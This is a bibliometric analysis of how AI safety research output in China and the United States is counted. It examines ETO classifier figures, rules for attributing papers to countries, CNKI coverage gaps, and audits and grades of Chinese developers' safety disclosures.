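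The classifier's rules could distort trends in two ways. Some rules use the publication date, so if the model learned that recent articles are more likely to be about safety, it would overstate growth. The keywords could instead cause it to undercount recent work, because ETO had built the classifier by mid-2023 and researchers have since adopted new terms, especially for work on language models. Schoeberl and colleagues warn that keyword lists go out of date in this way. Such an undercount would lower China's count proportionally more than that of the United States, because a larger share of China's output is recent.

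### What the label takes in

The Emerging Technology Observatory defines AI safety research as work on "ensuring that AI systems effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real use. It lists topics that this definition ordinarily includes or excludes.

| Ordinarily counts | Ordinarily doesn't count |
|---|---|
| Robustness to hostile, noisy or unfamiliar inputs | General gains in accuracy or efficiency |
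| Explainability | Most privacy-preserving machine learning |
| Unwanted bias, and ways to build fairness into a system | Philosophical arguments about what fairness is |
| Alignment with human values and intentions | Research agendas and polls of researchers |
| Testing, monitoring and control of systems | AI tools for preventing crime or detecting intruders |
| Systems that cooperate well with people | Effects on society at large, such as political instability |

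Data poisoning isn't on ETO's list by name, but it fits the definition, which allows for malicious inputs. Models of any size qualify, so a study that explains how a small program scores loan applications counts as much as one on deception in a frontier model.

ETO says the definition is broad by design, but it is still narrower than *anquan* in some respects. A method for training a medical model without exposing patients' records would probably not qualify, although a Chinese official could well call it *anquan*. ETO also treats an article as less likely to qualify if its main claim is a higher benchmark score. That is sensible for ordinary AI research, but it could exclude a paper that presents a new defence against attacks mainly through its scores.

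### The results, edition by edition

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) has published three sets of figures. The first appeared in its 2024 post. The second appeared in 2025 in *Still a drop in the bucket*, which has data through 2023. The latest is a table in the Almanac that gives counts by country for 2019 to 2024. For the first two sets, the American and Chinese counts below are the published shares multiplied by the world totals.

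| Years covered | World total | US share | US articles | China share | Chinese articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 40% | about 12,000 | 12% | about 3,600 |
| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 30% | about 13,500 | 12% | about 5,400 |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 | 21% | 11,829 | 12% | 6,772 |

The last world total follows from the shares. Dividing 11,829 by 21% gives about 56,300, and dividing 6,772 by 12% gives about 56,400. Because ETO rounds its shares to whole percentages, the true figure could be between about 55,000 and 57,500. The same calculation using the Almanac's table for the most-cited tenth of articles gives a total of about 55,600.

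The world's output of AI safety articles grew by 315% between 2017 and 2022 and by 312% between 2018 and 2023. In the latest table, American output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024 and Chinese output by 365%. If each country grew at an even rate, the United States would have gone from about 1,500 articles a year to 2,500, and China from about 460 to 2,100. The United States published 75% more articles than China over the six years, but by 2024 its lead would have been under 20%. China's growth rate is high partly because it started from a low number. Similarly, India's output grew by 1,481% but totals only 2,327 articles.

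Among organisations, Carnegie Mellon University leads with 646 articles, followed by Tsinghua University with 588 and the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 494. Three of the ten most prolific companies are Chinese, and together they have fewer articles than Tsinghua: Tencent has 162, Alibaba 125 and Baidu 76.

Safety makes up a much smaller share of AI research in China than in America. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI research* counted about 1.2 million AI articles from 2017 to 2022, 18% with American authors and 25% with Chinese authors. Dividing the safety counts for the same years by these totals gives a safety share of about 5.6% for America and 1.2% for China. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* gives similar shares for 2017 to 2021, 5% and 1%. It also reports that CSET had received over $100 million from Open Philanthropy,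 a charity mainly backed by a prominent advocate of AI safety. A low figure might suit a funder who thinks safety is neglected, but ETO's broad definition raises the figure.

### Why the American share fell from 40% to 21%

The American share almost halved between the first edition and the third, while China's stayed at 12%. The number of American articles barely changed, even though the later period replaced two early years with two more productive ones. Slower American growth explains part of this, but ETO's data changed too.

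One cause is articles with no recorded country. The Emerging Technology Observatory uses full counting and assigns articles to countries by the location of their authors' organisations. According to its *Documentation* for the Almanac, articles without this information stay in the world total, so each one lowers every country's share.

Many articles seem to have no recorded country. The world total rose by about 15,000 between the first and second editions, and American, Chinese and European authors account for roughly 5,700 of these. The other 9,300 must have had authors elsewhere or no recorded country. India, Britain, Canada, Australia and Japan have only about 8,400 articles in all six years of the latest table, so they can't have supplied most of the increase. The ten leading countries in that table account for at most 57% of its articles, and accounting for the rest would take 26 more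 countries with as many articles as Japan, which is tenth. Schoeberl and colleagues found that the country was unknown for 35% of arXiv papers, and safety researchers use arXiv heavily.

The published shares are too low because some articles have no country listed. If a quarter of the 56,000 articles lack one, the American share of the rest is 28% and the Chinese share is 16%.

These gaps can't be the whole explanation, though. If they affected both countries equally, the ratio of American to Chinese articles would stay the same, but it fell from 3.3 in the first edition to 2.5 in the second and 1.75 in the third. Faster Chinese growth accounts for some of that fall, and a correction to the data seems to account for the rest.

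In 2025, the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) stopped relying mainly on its suppliers' records of where authors worked and began identifying the organisations itself. ETO warned in *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* that some counts had gone down as a result. It confirms in *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* that the latest table uses the new data.

ETO hasn't said how much the correction changed American safety counts, but the growth rates allow a rough estimate. Suppose again that each country grew evenly, and extend the same rates back to 2017. The new data then imply the following counts for the earlier periods:

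| Years | US, as first published | US, implied by new data | China, as first published | China, implied by new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | 12,000 | 9,700 | 3,600 | 3,700 |
| 2018–2023 | 13,500 | 10,700 | 5,400 | 5,000 |

On this estimate, the American count fell by about a fifth in both periods, while the Chinese count changed much less. The assumption of even growth is crude, and if American output grew faster before 2019 than after, the true reduction was larger. ETO also removed Web of Science, a commercial database, and lost about 7% of its publications as a result. ETO found that this loss was fairly uniform across regions, so it can't explain why the American count fell so much more than the Chinese count.

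Without the correction, the latest American count would have been about 14,800, or 26% of the total. The correction therefore accounts for about five points of the 19-point fall. The other 14 points came from the world total growing faster than American output, partly through the addition of articles with no country.

A change of classifier probably contributed little. ETO's log of major changes for October 2025 lists the new method for identifying organisations, new research fields and new data sources, but no new safety classifier. A new classifier would also have had to drop American papers while keeping nearly all the Chinese ones.

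The 21% figure is therefore based on better information about where authors work than the 40% figure, but it still understates the share among articles whose country is known. Anyone who treats the three editions as a trend will mistake a correction for a decline in American research. ETO describes its numbers as "fuzzy estimates", and comparisons between editions are even less precise.

### Correcting the counts for errors

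The correction for precision and recall from the invented example also works on ETO's totals. The worldwide total becomes 56,000 × 0.731 ÷ 0.798, or about 51,300 articles. The same calculation gives 10,800 for the United States and 6,200 for China. The corrections are small because the number of irrelevant articles the classifier includes is only slightly larger than the number of relevant ones it misses.

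This accounts for only the second classifier. If the first passes 81% to 87% of safety articles, as it does with other AI papers, the world total rises to between 59,000 and 63,000.

A larger uncertainty is whether the 73.1% precision applies to the Almanac. Precision depends on how common safety articles are, because a classifier that sorts through more irrelevant articles has more chances to mislabel one as relevant. ETO also published a score for the classifier's performance on non-safety papers, and the two sets of scores together imply that about 31% of the test articles were about safety. About 2% or 3% of all AI articles are about safety.

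The test scores also imply that the classifier wrongly flagged about 13% of the non-safety articles in the test set. Its error rate across the Almanac's roughly 2 million AI articles must be far lower, because at 13% it would wrongly flag about 250,000, and it flags only 56,000 in total. The test set probably had a higher rate because it contained many borderline cases. Nobody outside ETO can tell how much lower the rate is on the full set, and small differences in it greatly change the corrected world total. At 0.5%, precision is about 83% and the total is 58,000, while at 2%, precision is about 30% and the total is 21,000.

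The comparison between China and the United States is more reliable than either country's total, provided that the classifier makes the same errors on both countries' papers. ETO publishes no accuracy figures by country. The classifier might miss a larger share of relevant Chinese papers because its rules depend heavily on English phrases. A Chinese researcher translating *anquan* might write "secure" or "trustworthy" where an American would write "safe". Chinese authors may also publish in venues that the rules don't cover.

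The table shows what lower recall would do to the Chinese total, with precision the same for both countries and American recall at 79.8%.

| Recall for Chinese papers | Corrected Chinese total | American articles for each Chinese one |
|---|---|---|
| 79.8% | 6,200 | 1.75 |
| 70% | 7,100 | 1.5 |
| 60% | 8,300 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 9,900 | 1.1 |
| 46% | 10,800 | 1.0 |

The American lead would disappear only if the classifier missed more than half of Chinese safety papers. That would be a very large difference in recall, so the United States probably published more over the six years, at least in articles with English titles or abstracts. The size of its lead is much less certain. Lower recall for Chinese papers would raise the estimated Chinese total, but lower precision would reduce it. A precision of 55% with a recall of 60% would leave the total at 6,200.

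China's figures can be more sensitive to the counting method than American ones. In a CSET study, Schoeberl and colleagues compared four ways of finding AI papers in a corpus that then included Chinese-language articles. The American share was 13% or 14% with every method, but the Chinese share ranged from 35% to 44%. Some of that range reflects how each method handles Chinese text, so the figures for AI safety research may vary less.

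Outsiders can check some of this because the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) publishes its labels for individual papers. Its *Documentation* for this dataset describes a safety label for every paper in OpenAlex that the first classifier marked as AI. A researcher could get a fair estimate of precision in a week or two by reading 200 flagged papers from Chinese institutions. Estimating recall would take much longer. At ETO's reported accuracy, the classifier missed about 10,000 safety articles among more than 1.9 million unflagged ones, so a random sample of 1,000 unflagged articles would contain about five. It would be faster to take Chinese safety papers that people have already identified, such as those in Concordia AI's database, and check how many have ETO's safety label.

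## Which languages are read and which papers count as Chinese

The number of AI safety papers attributed to China can change even when Chinese researchers' output doesn't. It falls if analysts lose access to Chinese journals. It also depends on whether analysts treat a Microsoft laboratory in Beijing, or a ByteDance team in the United States, as Chinese.

### Losing CNKI

CNKI is hard to replace as a source. East View, an American distributor, claims that CNKI's journal database covers 99.9% of mainland China's academic journals and holds over 60 million full-text articles. CSET's corpus once included CNKI. *Counting AI Research* explains that CSET added it to mainly English-language sources to get a broader view, and that its counts could differ from other people's as a result.

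The effect of leaving out CNKI can be estimated from figures that Schoeberl and colleagues published in July 2023, when CSET's corpus still included it. Their English-only classifier found 2.7 million AI publications since 2010. Of these, 38% had an author at a Chinese institution, and 19% had Chinese text in the title or abstract as well as English. If every publication in that 19% came from a Chinese institution and was available only through CNKI, removing CNKI would reduce the total to 2.2 million, lower China's share from 38% to 23%, and raise the American share from 14% to 17%. ETO later found similar shares, 25% and 18%, for 2017 to 2022, but the years differ, so the match may be partly luck.

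Requiring an article to have an English title or abstract matters much less. Schoeberl and colleagues also ran a keyword search with 104 English and 35 Chinese terms, which put China's share at 44%. But 96% of the results had some English text. Even if the other 4% were all Chinese, dropping them would lower China's share only to about 42%. The rest of the gap between 44% and 38% must come from the keywords and the classifier picking different papers.

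The rule has little effect because most of the Chinese-language articles also had English titles or abstracts. In the keyword results, 26% of publications had Chinese text and at most 4% lacked English, so at least 22% had both. The Almanac's definition of an English-language article would therefore admit many articles written in Chinese. They are missing because the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) can't obtain the records. ETO blames "Chinese policies" and says many other organisations outside China have also lost access.

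This loss could greatly affect counts of safety research. The Almanac gives the United States about 5,060 more safety articles than China. In the 2023 classifier results, publications with Chinese text made up half of China's AI output (19 of the 38 percentage points). If that ratio held for 2019 to 2024, the missing literature would be about as large as the Chinese literature that ETO covers. Including it would then erase the American lead if safety articles were three quarters as common in the missing literature as in the covered literature.

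It is hard to judge whether safety is that common in Chinese journals. Toner and Acharya found no new clusters when they searched with Chinese keywords, but they didn't search for fairness or for systems that cooperate well with people, and ETO counts both as safety. Many Chinese journal articles could qualify under those headings, so the American lead is uncertain once CNKI's articles are included.

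### Changes in coverage that look like changes in research

*Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex* (2025) examined odd swings in China's yearly totals in OpenAlex, one of ETO's five sources. The swings disappeared when the researchers removed the records that OpenAlex had collected from CNKI. They found only 5,140 publications from 2000 to 2023 labelled as Chinese-language, 46 of them from CNKI, and concluded that OpenAlex had largely stopped indexing CNKI.

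They hadn't expected CNKI to affect the number of English-language publications much, because it mainly holds Chinese text. It did, probably because, as in CSET's corpus, a record with an English title can be mistaken for an English-language article whatever language the article is in.

A published series can also change its coverage without changing its title. Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2025), which uses CSET's figures, covered "English- and Chinese-language" publications from 2014 to 2022. The 2026 release covers 2016 to 2024 but only includes articles with an English title or abstract. Anyone who combined the early years from the first release with the later years from the second could find a slowdown in Chinese research that never happened.

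Restoring CNKI would bring back some double counting along with the articles. ETO merges duplicate records partly by comparing titles and abstracts, which doesn't work when one database has an article's title in Chinese and another has it in English. ETO then has to rely on other details, such as the list of references. If those are missing too, it counts the article twice, which would mostly inflate China's total.

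There is a reasonable case for counting only English-language papers, though the worldwide share of academic publishing in English is weak evidence about China, which has a large publishing industry of its own. The supplement to *China leads scientific trends; the West launches new ones* (2026) puts that share at 80% to 95%, depending on the field, and rising. Linking topics across languages is also difficult, according to the supplement, and *anquan* is a good example.

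Analysts have mostly relied on international databases. *Does the Web of Science Accurately Represent Chinese Scientific Performance?* (2018) reviewed 70 bibliometric articles (statistical studies of publications) on Chinese research. It found that 59 used international databases and 25 used Chinese ones, including 14 that used both. The paper noted that nobody knew how well the international databases represented Chinese output.

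### What a count in Chinese would contain

Chinese institutions use 人工智能安全, the obvious search term for counting safety research in CNKI, mainly for matters other than frontier risk. Searching for it therefore changes the subject of the count as well as the language. *The State of AI Safety in China* found that several influential industry associations had set up projects on AI safety and security, but that these dealt mostly with content and data. One of them, the AI Industry Alliance of China, published a safety benchmark that concentrates on those two subjects but also touches on frontier concerns, testing whether a model appeals for rights or shows "anti-humanity tendencies".

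An article by an engineer at a committee of the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces, is harder to classify. The engineer wrote that loss of control over AI could threaten humanity's existence, but most of the article was about generative AI's threat to political, military, economic and cyber security. A search for 人工智能安全 could well return such an article, but Concordia AI's database of technical papers would leave it out, and ETO's definition ordinarily excludes effects on society at large.

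Counts of technical papers miss legal scholarship on frontier risk, and a search in Chinese would mix it with articles on data protection. By May 2024, Chinese scholars had published two expert drafts of a national AI law, one from a team led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and the other from a team led by Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law. Concordia AI picked out provisions from the drafts, including special oversight of large foundation models and a clause on the value alignment of artificial general intelligence. A journal article defending such a clause would be about frontier risk, but it wouldn't be technical research.

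The search phrase also affects how many of the relevant papers are found. Someone writing in Chinese about aligning a large model might use 对齐 (alignment) throughout and never write 人工智能安全 (AI safety). Searching separately for 人工智能 (artificial intelligence) and 安全 (safety or security) would find more of this work, but it would also return articles on using AI to detect network intrusions, because 安全 is part of the Chinese word for cybersecurity.

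Police research could produce similar false matches. The Ministry of Public Security has a growing interest in surveillance, so its researchers may well write about AI and 安全 without studying whether AI is safe. In a study of Chinese security bodies, CSET compared the number of AI publications by ministry researchers in CNKI with the number in its own corpus without CNKI.

Another reason CNKI wouldn't simply complete the existing counts is that Concordia AI takes much of its material from preprints, while CNKI's journal database consists of journal articles. A Chinese-language count might therefore overlap very little with Concordia AI's list. Adding the two totals would also combine two definitions of safety.

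The AGILE Index, a Chinese-led comparison of how countries govern AI, is even further from a count of safety research. A country can improve its governance by passing a law or setting up a regulator without anyone publishing a paper on controlling a model. Its score would therefore be weak evidence of how much technical safety work it does.

### Who counts as Chinese

Analysts can use three rules to decide whether a paper is Chinese. The Emerging Technology Observatory requires at least one author at an organisation in China, and Concordia AI requires a substantial Chinese contribution. A third option is to go by where the anchor authors work, since they guide the research and so arguably determine where it comes from.

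The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) assigns papers to countries by where their authors work, regardless of citizenship or birthplace. In its example, a professor born and raised in Chicago moves from Texas to Tokyo. Her new articles count for Japan, while the ones she wrote in Texas still count for the United States. Articles by a Chinese scholar at Stanford likewise count for the United States. Notes in ETO's tables refer to "author nationality", which could mislead a reader, because the tables record employers.

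The rule may also assign an author to a country other than the one where they work. According to ETO, its software matches each author's employer to an entry in the Research Organization Registry, a public list of research organisations, and takes the country from that entry. If there is no entry, a model identifies the country. This method is accurate for a university with one campus, but it may assign an author at a multinational company to the country of its headquarters rather than the country of their office.

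#### Microsoft Research Asia

Concordia AI treats Microsoft Research Asia, whose main laboratory is in Beijing, as Chinese. How ETO classifies a paper from there depends on whether the software matches the author's employer to the laboratory or to Microsoft, which the Almanac lists as American.

If the software wrongly matched the laboratory to Microsoft, the laboratory's preprint on chemical misuse, written with the University of Science and Technology of China, would count once for China and once for the United States. It would look like a collaboration between the two countries even if everyone involved worked in China. A paper written by the laboratory alone would not count toward China's total.

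Some analysts deliberately group subsidiaries and research laboratories under their parent companies, as the writer Dror Poleg does in a chart of company research based on OpenAlex. This is sensible for comparing companies, but it would make the chart a poor source for comparing countries.

Counting Microsoft's Beijing papers as Chinese can't change ETO's safety totals much. The Almanac lists 326 Microsoft safety articles worldwide. Even if all of them came from Beijing and none already counted for China, adding them would raise the Chinese total by less than 5%. A single doubtful case matters more in Concordia AI's 2024 list of 11 key groups, where it makes up 9% of the total.

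#### ByteDance

ByteDance's American team is the reverse case, and its work was recognised. *The State of AI Safety in China* mentions that the Center for AI Safety, an American organisation, listed a ByteDance paper on unlearning among the best machine-learning safety papers of 2023.

ETO might count that paper for China even though ETO's rule appears to be about location, because software that matches the authors to ByteDance would probably find that the company's headquarters is in China. Concordia AI listed the team but left it off the chart of locations, which is a reasonable compromise if readers notice the footnote.

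Whether to count papers by a Chinese company's American team depends on the question. The papers are relevant if an official wants to know whether Chinese companies pay for safety research, but they are much weaker evidence of how many people in China can do such work. The answer may also have changed since 2024. Concordia AI's newsletter has reported on a new safety department at ByteDance, and if its staff work in China, their papers would count whether analysts go by ownership or by location.

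This case barely affects ETO's total. ByteDance isn't among the ten companies with the most safety articles, and the tenth, Baidu, has 76, so ByteDance can account for at most about 1% of China's 6,772 articles.

#### Hong Kong

Hong Kong, whose universities have strong computer science departments, has its own country code in the international standard that ETO uses. ETO warns that special administrative regions may or may not appear separately from the countries they belong to. Concordia AI, by contrast, includes Ma Yi's group at the University of Hong Kong in its survey of Chinese research.

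If ETO lists Hong Kong separately, Hong Kong must have fewer safety articles than Japan, which is tenth in the Almanac's table with 931. Adding Hong Kong's articles to China's would raise China's total by less than 14%, and by even less if many of them already have mainland authors. Adding them could still change the total more than Microsoft and ByteDance could together.

Similar university names can also lead to misclassified papers. The Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, which took part in a deepfake detection study that Concordia AI mentions, is on the mainland. Software that confused it with the older university in Hong Kong would assign its papers to Hong Kong.

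#### Chinese scholars abroad

ETO's rule excludes papers by Chinese scholars who work abroad unless a co-author works in China. The anchor rule would usually exclude them too. Concordia AI's wording doesn't make clear whether they count.

To count papers by origin, analysts would have to guess nationality from names, and they would wrongly include many Americans and Singaporeans. Counting by employer is more reliable, but a single-author paper can count for two countries if its author has joint appointments, such as posts in Boston and Beijing.

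### Dividing the credit

After deciding which authors are Chinese, analysts must decide how much of each paper to credit to China. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) used fractional counts based on OpenAlex and found that China's share of all AI publications rose from under 5% in 2000 to nearly 36% in 2025. The 2025 figure is provisional because OpenAlex was still adding papers from that year.

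Hung illustrates the method with a paper by four authors in the United States, one in China and one in France, for which China receives a sixth of the credit. Fractional counting can also mean giving each country an equal share, which would double China's credit to a third. Two analysts using "fractional counting" can therefore get different results from the same papers. Neither version solves the problem of joint appointments, which Hung acknowledges as a limitation.

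Counting rules are one reason reputable organisations disagree about which country leads. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), which divides credit by author, found that China produced more highly cited machine-learning research than the United States and that the two were about level in natural language processing. CSET's *Studying Tech Competition through Research Output* repeated the comparison with full counting and found the United States ahead in both. But it also used a different corpus and different methods of selecting papers and ranking citations, so the disagreement can't be attributed to the counting rule alone.

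CSET's figures suggest that the rule for counting joint papers usually has a modest effect. In 2021, papers with authors in both the United States and China made up 28% of America's highly cited AI papers and about 17% of China's. Because these are the same papers, China's total must have been about 1.65 times America's. Splitting each joint paper evenly between the two countries would reduce the American total by 14% and the Chinese total by 8.5%, raising the ratio to about 1.75.

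Full counting helps the country with the smaller total, which in ETO's safety counts is China. If 17% of China's safety articles also had American authors, splitting those articles evenly between the two countries would increase the American lead from 1.75 to about 1.8 articles for each Chinese one.

### Five invented papers

The papers in this table are invented. The fractional column divides credit for each paper equally among its authors. The anchor column counts a paper as Chinese if its last two authors both work in China. All three columns are based on where authors work and count Hong Kong as part of China.

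| Invented paper | Authors, in order | Full | Fractional | Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | One at a Shenzhen company, four at a Shanghai university | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | One in Beijing, one in Paris, four in California | 1 | 0.17 | 0 |
| C | Four at an American company's Beijing laboratory | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | Four at a Chinese company's California office | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | Two in Boston, two at a Hong Kong university | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
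| **China's total** | | **4** | **2.67** | **3** |

Classifying papers by the company's headquarters instead of the workplace removes paper C and adds paper D, which changes the list but leaves all three totals the same. Two databases can therefore have the same total but count different papers as Chinese. Treating Hong Kong separately removes paper E and lowers the totals to 3, 2.17 and 2.

A reader looking for a substantial Chinese contribution would presumably accept A, C and E. Concordia AI's treatment of ByteDance suggests that D would qualify too. B would probably fail, since only one of its six authors works in China. The total is four, as under full counting, but with D in place of B.

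The count varies much more when the rules are combined. An analyst who requires both a Chinese owner and a Chinese workplace, treats Hong Kong separately and uses the anchor rule would count only paper A. An analyst who accepts either a Chinese owner or a Chinese workplace, includes Hong Kong and uses full counting would count all five papers.

### How company authors disappear

Paper A counts as Chinese under every rule, but the Shenzhen company's share of it varies. Full counting by organisation gives the company and the university one paper each. Fractional counting gives the company a fifth of a paper. The anchor rule gives the company nothing because the last two authors work at the university.

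Peking University wrote its study of backdoor attacks on agents with WeChat AI, a team at Tencent, and a Tsinghua University group worked with the company RealAI to test Bard and GPT-4V. If university professors are listed last on these papers, Concordia AI's method for finding key groups would credit only the universities. A company could contribute to a dozen such papers without appearing on the list of key groups. The small number of companies on that list is therefore weak evidence that Chinese companies do little safety research.

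ETO credits every organisation on a paper, which avoids this problem, but it doesn't link parts of an organisation to the whole. If authors give their employer as "WeChat AI" and the software doesn't match that name to Tencent, the paper won't count toward Tencent's total. Poleg's method, which folds laboratories into their parent organisations, would count it if OpenAlex records who owns the laboratory.

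There may be fewer hidden company papers in China than there would be in the United States. NetEase, a Chinese web portal, carried a comparison in which 37% of researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had ties to industry, against fewer than 15% at Chinese universities. The comparison covers AI in general, and "ties" could mean many things besides writing papers together. Analysts could check directly by listing every author's employer for the papers in Concordia AI's database, then counting university, company and joint papers separately.

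## Audits of what Chinese AI developers disclose

A paper count can miss company researchers, but the models their employers release are public, so analysts can list them. An audit of disclosures starts from such a list and checks what each developer published about each model's safety. Unlike a paper count, the audit covers a known number of cases in which a result could have appeared, so analysts can see which models have no published safety results.

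### The SemiAnalysis audit

SemiAnalysis, a California technology research firm, examined models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine Chinese companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. Reuters reported the findings on 9 October 2026, and the Arabic news site Arab48 described the method in some detail.

The researchers listed 857 models, of which 741 were intended for products and 116 were research models. For each one, they recorded the release date, the licence and whether outsiders could download the weights. They then searched model cards (developers' descriptions of a model and its performance), release notes and technical reports for a safety result they could match to that model.

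A qualifying result had to contain a measurement or a substantive finding. According to The Indian Express, it could concern harmful output, resistance to jailbreaks, toxicity, privacy, refusal behaviour or dangerous capabilities. A general claim that a developer had trained or evaluated a model for safety didn't qualify. DeepSeek's public document on how it trains its models contains claims of this kind. In it, Arab48 reports, the company says it runs safety evaluations and simulated attacks and has internal systems for managing risk. The document doesn't give results for any particular model.

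| Outcome | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| Result published and matched to the model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Result available at or before launch (included in the 31) | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |
| Unexplained remainder | 13 | 1.5% |

Press accounts of the audit include no explanation for the remaining 13 releases. Their developers may have published something about safety that didn't meet the definition, such as a result for a whole family of models. Counting all 13 as disclosures would raise the total to only 44 releases, or 5.1%, which would hardly change the conclusion.

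For 22 of the 31 models, no result was available at launch, so people could have been using them before one was published. Anyone who had downloaded the weights could keep using them whatever the tests showed. Late publication also lowers the rate for recent models. A model released in August 2026 had only a few weeks to get a result before the audit's cutoff, so some of the 813 may have one later.

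### What the 3.6% depends on

SemiAnalysis did not count a result for a main model as covering its other sizes and versions. This is defensible because developers often release the same model in several sizes, and a small one can behave differently from a large one. But a developer that tests only the largest of eight sizes gets credit for one release in eight, even if the other seven are minor variants.

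The four companies below are invented. A family is a group of releases that differ mainly in size, and each published result belongs to a different family.

| Invented company | Releases | Families | Published results | Share of releases | Share of families |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 8 | 4 | 10% | 50% |
| B | 10 | 5 | 2 | 20% | 40% |
| C | 30 | 6 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| D | 20 | 5 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
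| **Total** | **100** | **24** | **6** | **6%** | **25%** |

Company B looks twice as open as company A when releases are counted, but A looks more open when model families are counted. Because developers differ in how they name versions and sizes, SemiAnalysis warned readers not to use its company rates as a safety ranking.

The long period also affects the rate. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) has a headline in the present tense, but the audit starts almost two years before ChatGPT's release. If half of the 857 releases came out before 2024 and none of those had a result, the rate for the later half would be about 7.2%. That would still be low, but readers who want to know how companies behave now need a breakdown by year. Leaving out the research models would make less difference, since the rate for product models would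 be only 4.2% even if all 31 results belonged to them.

SemiAnalysis also reported that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published dangerous-capability tests spanning cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. This finding avoids most of the problems with the overall rate, because small variants and old research models don't affect it. However, the standard is strict, since a developer with thorough cyber and biological tests but no loss-of-control test fails it, just like a developer with no tests.

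The 3.6% figure has the opposite weakness, because a single toxicity score is enough for a release to count as disclosed. An audit could record separately which risks each developer had covered for each model. CAISI, an American government centre that assesses AI models, did this on a small scale in its report on Z.ai's GLM-5.2. It gave its own results for agent security, including tests of whether attackers could hijack the model through emails, calendar events and documents, and noted that Z.ai had reported no results for benchmarks of that kind.

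The audit can't rule out unpublished tests, and it has no American figure for comparison. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports or model cards for some major launches, but a fair comparison would also include their older, smaller and experimental models. Their disclosure rate under the same rules could be far lower than those well-known documents suggest.

### Five of ten companies

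The finding NDTV cited, that five of ten leading Chinese developers reported safety evaluations, sounds much more favourable. In The Cognitive Revolution, Labenz traces it to the 2026 edition of *The State of AI Safety in China*, which Concordia AI released on 14 July. He says the five had recently published a safety evaluation with a model, but don't necessarily do so for every release.

A company can pass Concordia AI's test with one evaluation, while SemiAnalysis looks for a result for every model. The nine developers SemiAnalysis covered released an average of about 95 models each, and only 3.6% of those releases had a result. If five developers produced all 31 results, 56% of the developers would have disclosed something. Those five would have published about six results each, which would cover about 6.5% of their models if they released an average number.

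The release figure doesn't show what share of companies published at least one result. That share could be anywhere from 11%, if one developer published all 31 results, to 100%, if all nine published a few each.

SemiAnalysis's count of results available at launch is a stricter check, because Labenz describes the five companies as publishing their evaluations with the models. If each company published one evaluation, they would account for only five of the nine launches that SemiAnalysis found. Some of Concordia AI's cases may also be missing from the audit, because at least one of its ten companies can't be among SemiAnalysis's nine. Both figures could be right even if the two organisations agree about what counts as an evaluation, though they may not.

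The company figure is better for judging whether publishing safety tests is an established practice in China. The release figure is more useful to someone choosing a Chinese model to build on, because a company's evaluation of its flagship may not apply to the smaller version they want to use.

### Grading companies instead of counting disclosures

A company can publish many safety results and still test badly or have no plan for dangerous capabilities. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) tries to assess this by grading companies on their safety practices. It comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies, including Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai.

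The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas. They gave it to a panel of seven experts, including Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng, the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Each expert graded the areas that matched their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades for each area, then averaged the six areas to get an overall score, on a scale where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

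| Area | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | F | F |
| Current harms | C- | C- | D- |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F |
| Existential safety | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- |
| **Overall** | **D- (0.88)** | **D- (0.87)** | **F (0.47)** |

All three Chinese companies got their best grade for current harms. Much of the evidence in that area comes from safety benchmarks such as Stanford University's HELM, which measure how a model performs whether or not its developer publishes any results. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud did better in that area than Meta, which got a D-, and xAI, which got an F. The risk assessment grade, which covers tests of dangerous capabilities, access for outside testers, and rewards for people who find safety flaws, depends far more on disclosure. All three Chinese companies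 failed risk assessment, while Meta got a D+ and xAI a D-.

The low overall grades therefore partly reflect a lack of disclosure. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that its reliance on public information makes it hard to tell whether a company has poor safety practices or just doesn't disclose them. It also can't verify what companies claim, so a company could get a higher grade by publishing an inaccurate safety report than by publishing nothing.

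The panel accepted a much wider range of evidence than SemiAnalysis did. Besides model cards and research papers, it considered company policies, interviews with executives, news reports and a 35-question survey. Z.ai returned the survey, but Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek didn't. Responding is one of the indicators, so Z.ai could gain credit for taking part as well as for its answers. That may be enough to explain its lead of 0.01 over Alibaba Cloud.

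Five of the ten indicators for information sharing concern voluntary participation. They include that survey, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. A Chinese company could publish every safety test it ran and still lose marks for not joining the European code. The institute gave reviewers a summary of the relevant Chinese rules for each area to help them judge Chinese companies in context.

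The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), came out in December. It placed the three Chinese companies in a second tier with Meta and xAI, and reported promising signs that some of that group might narrow the gap with the leaders. By July, Meta had risen from D to D+, while Z.ai had fallen from D to D- and DeepSeek from D to F. Alibaba Cloud had stayed at D-.

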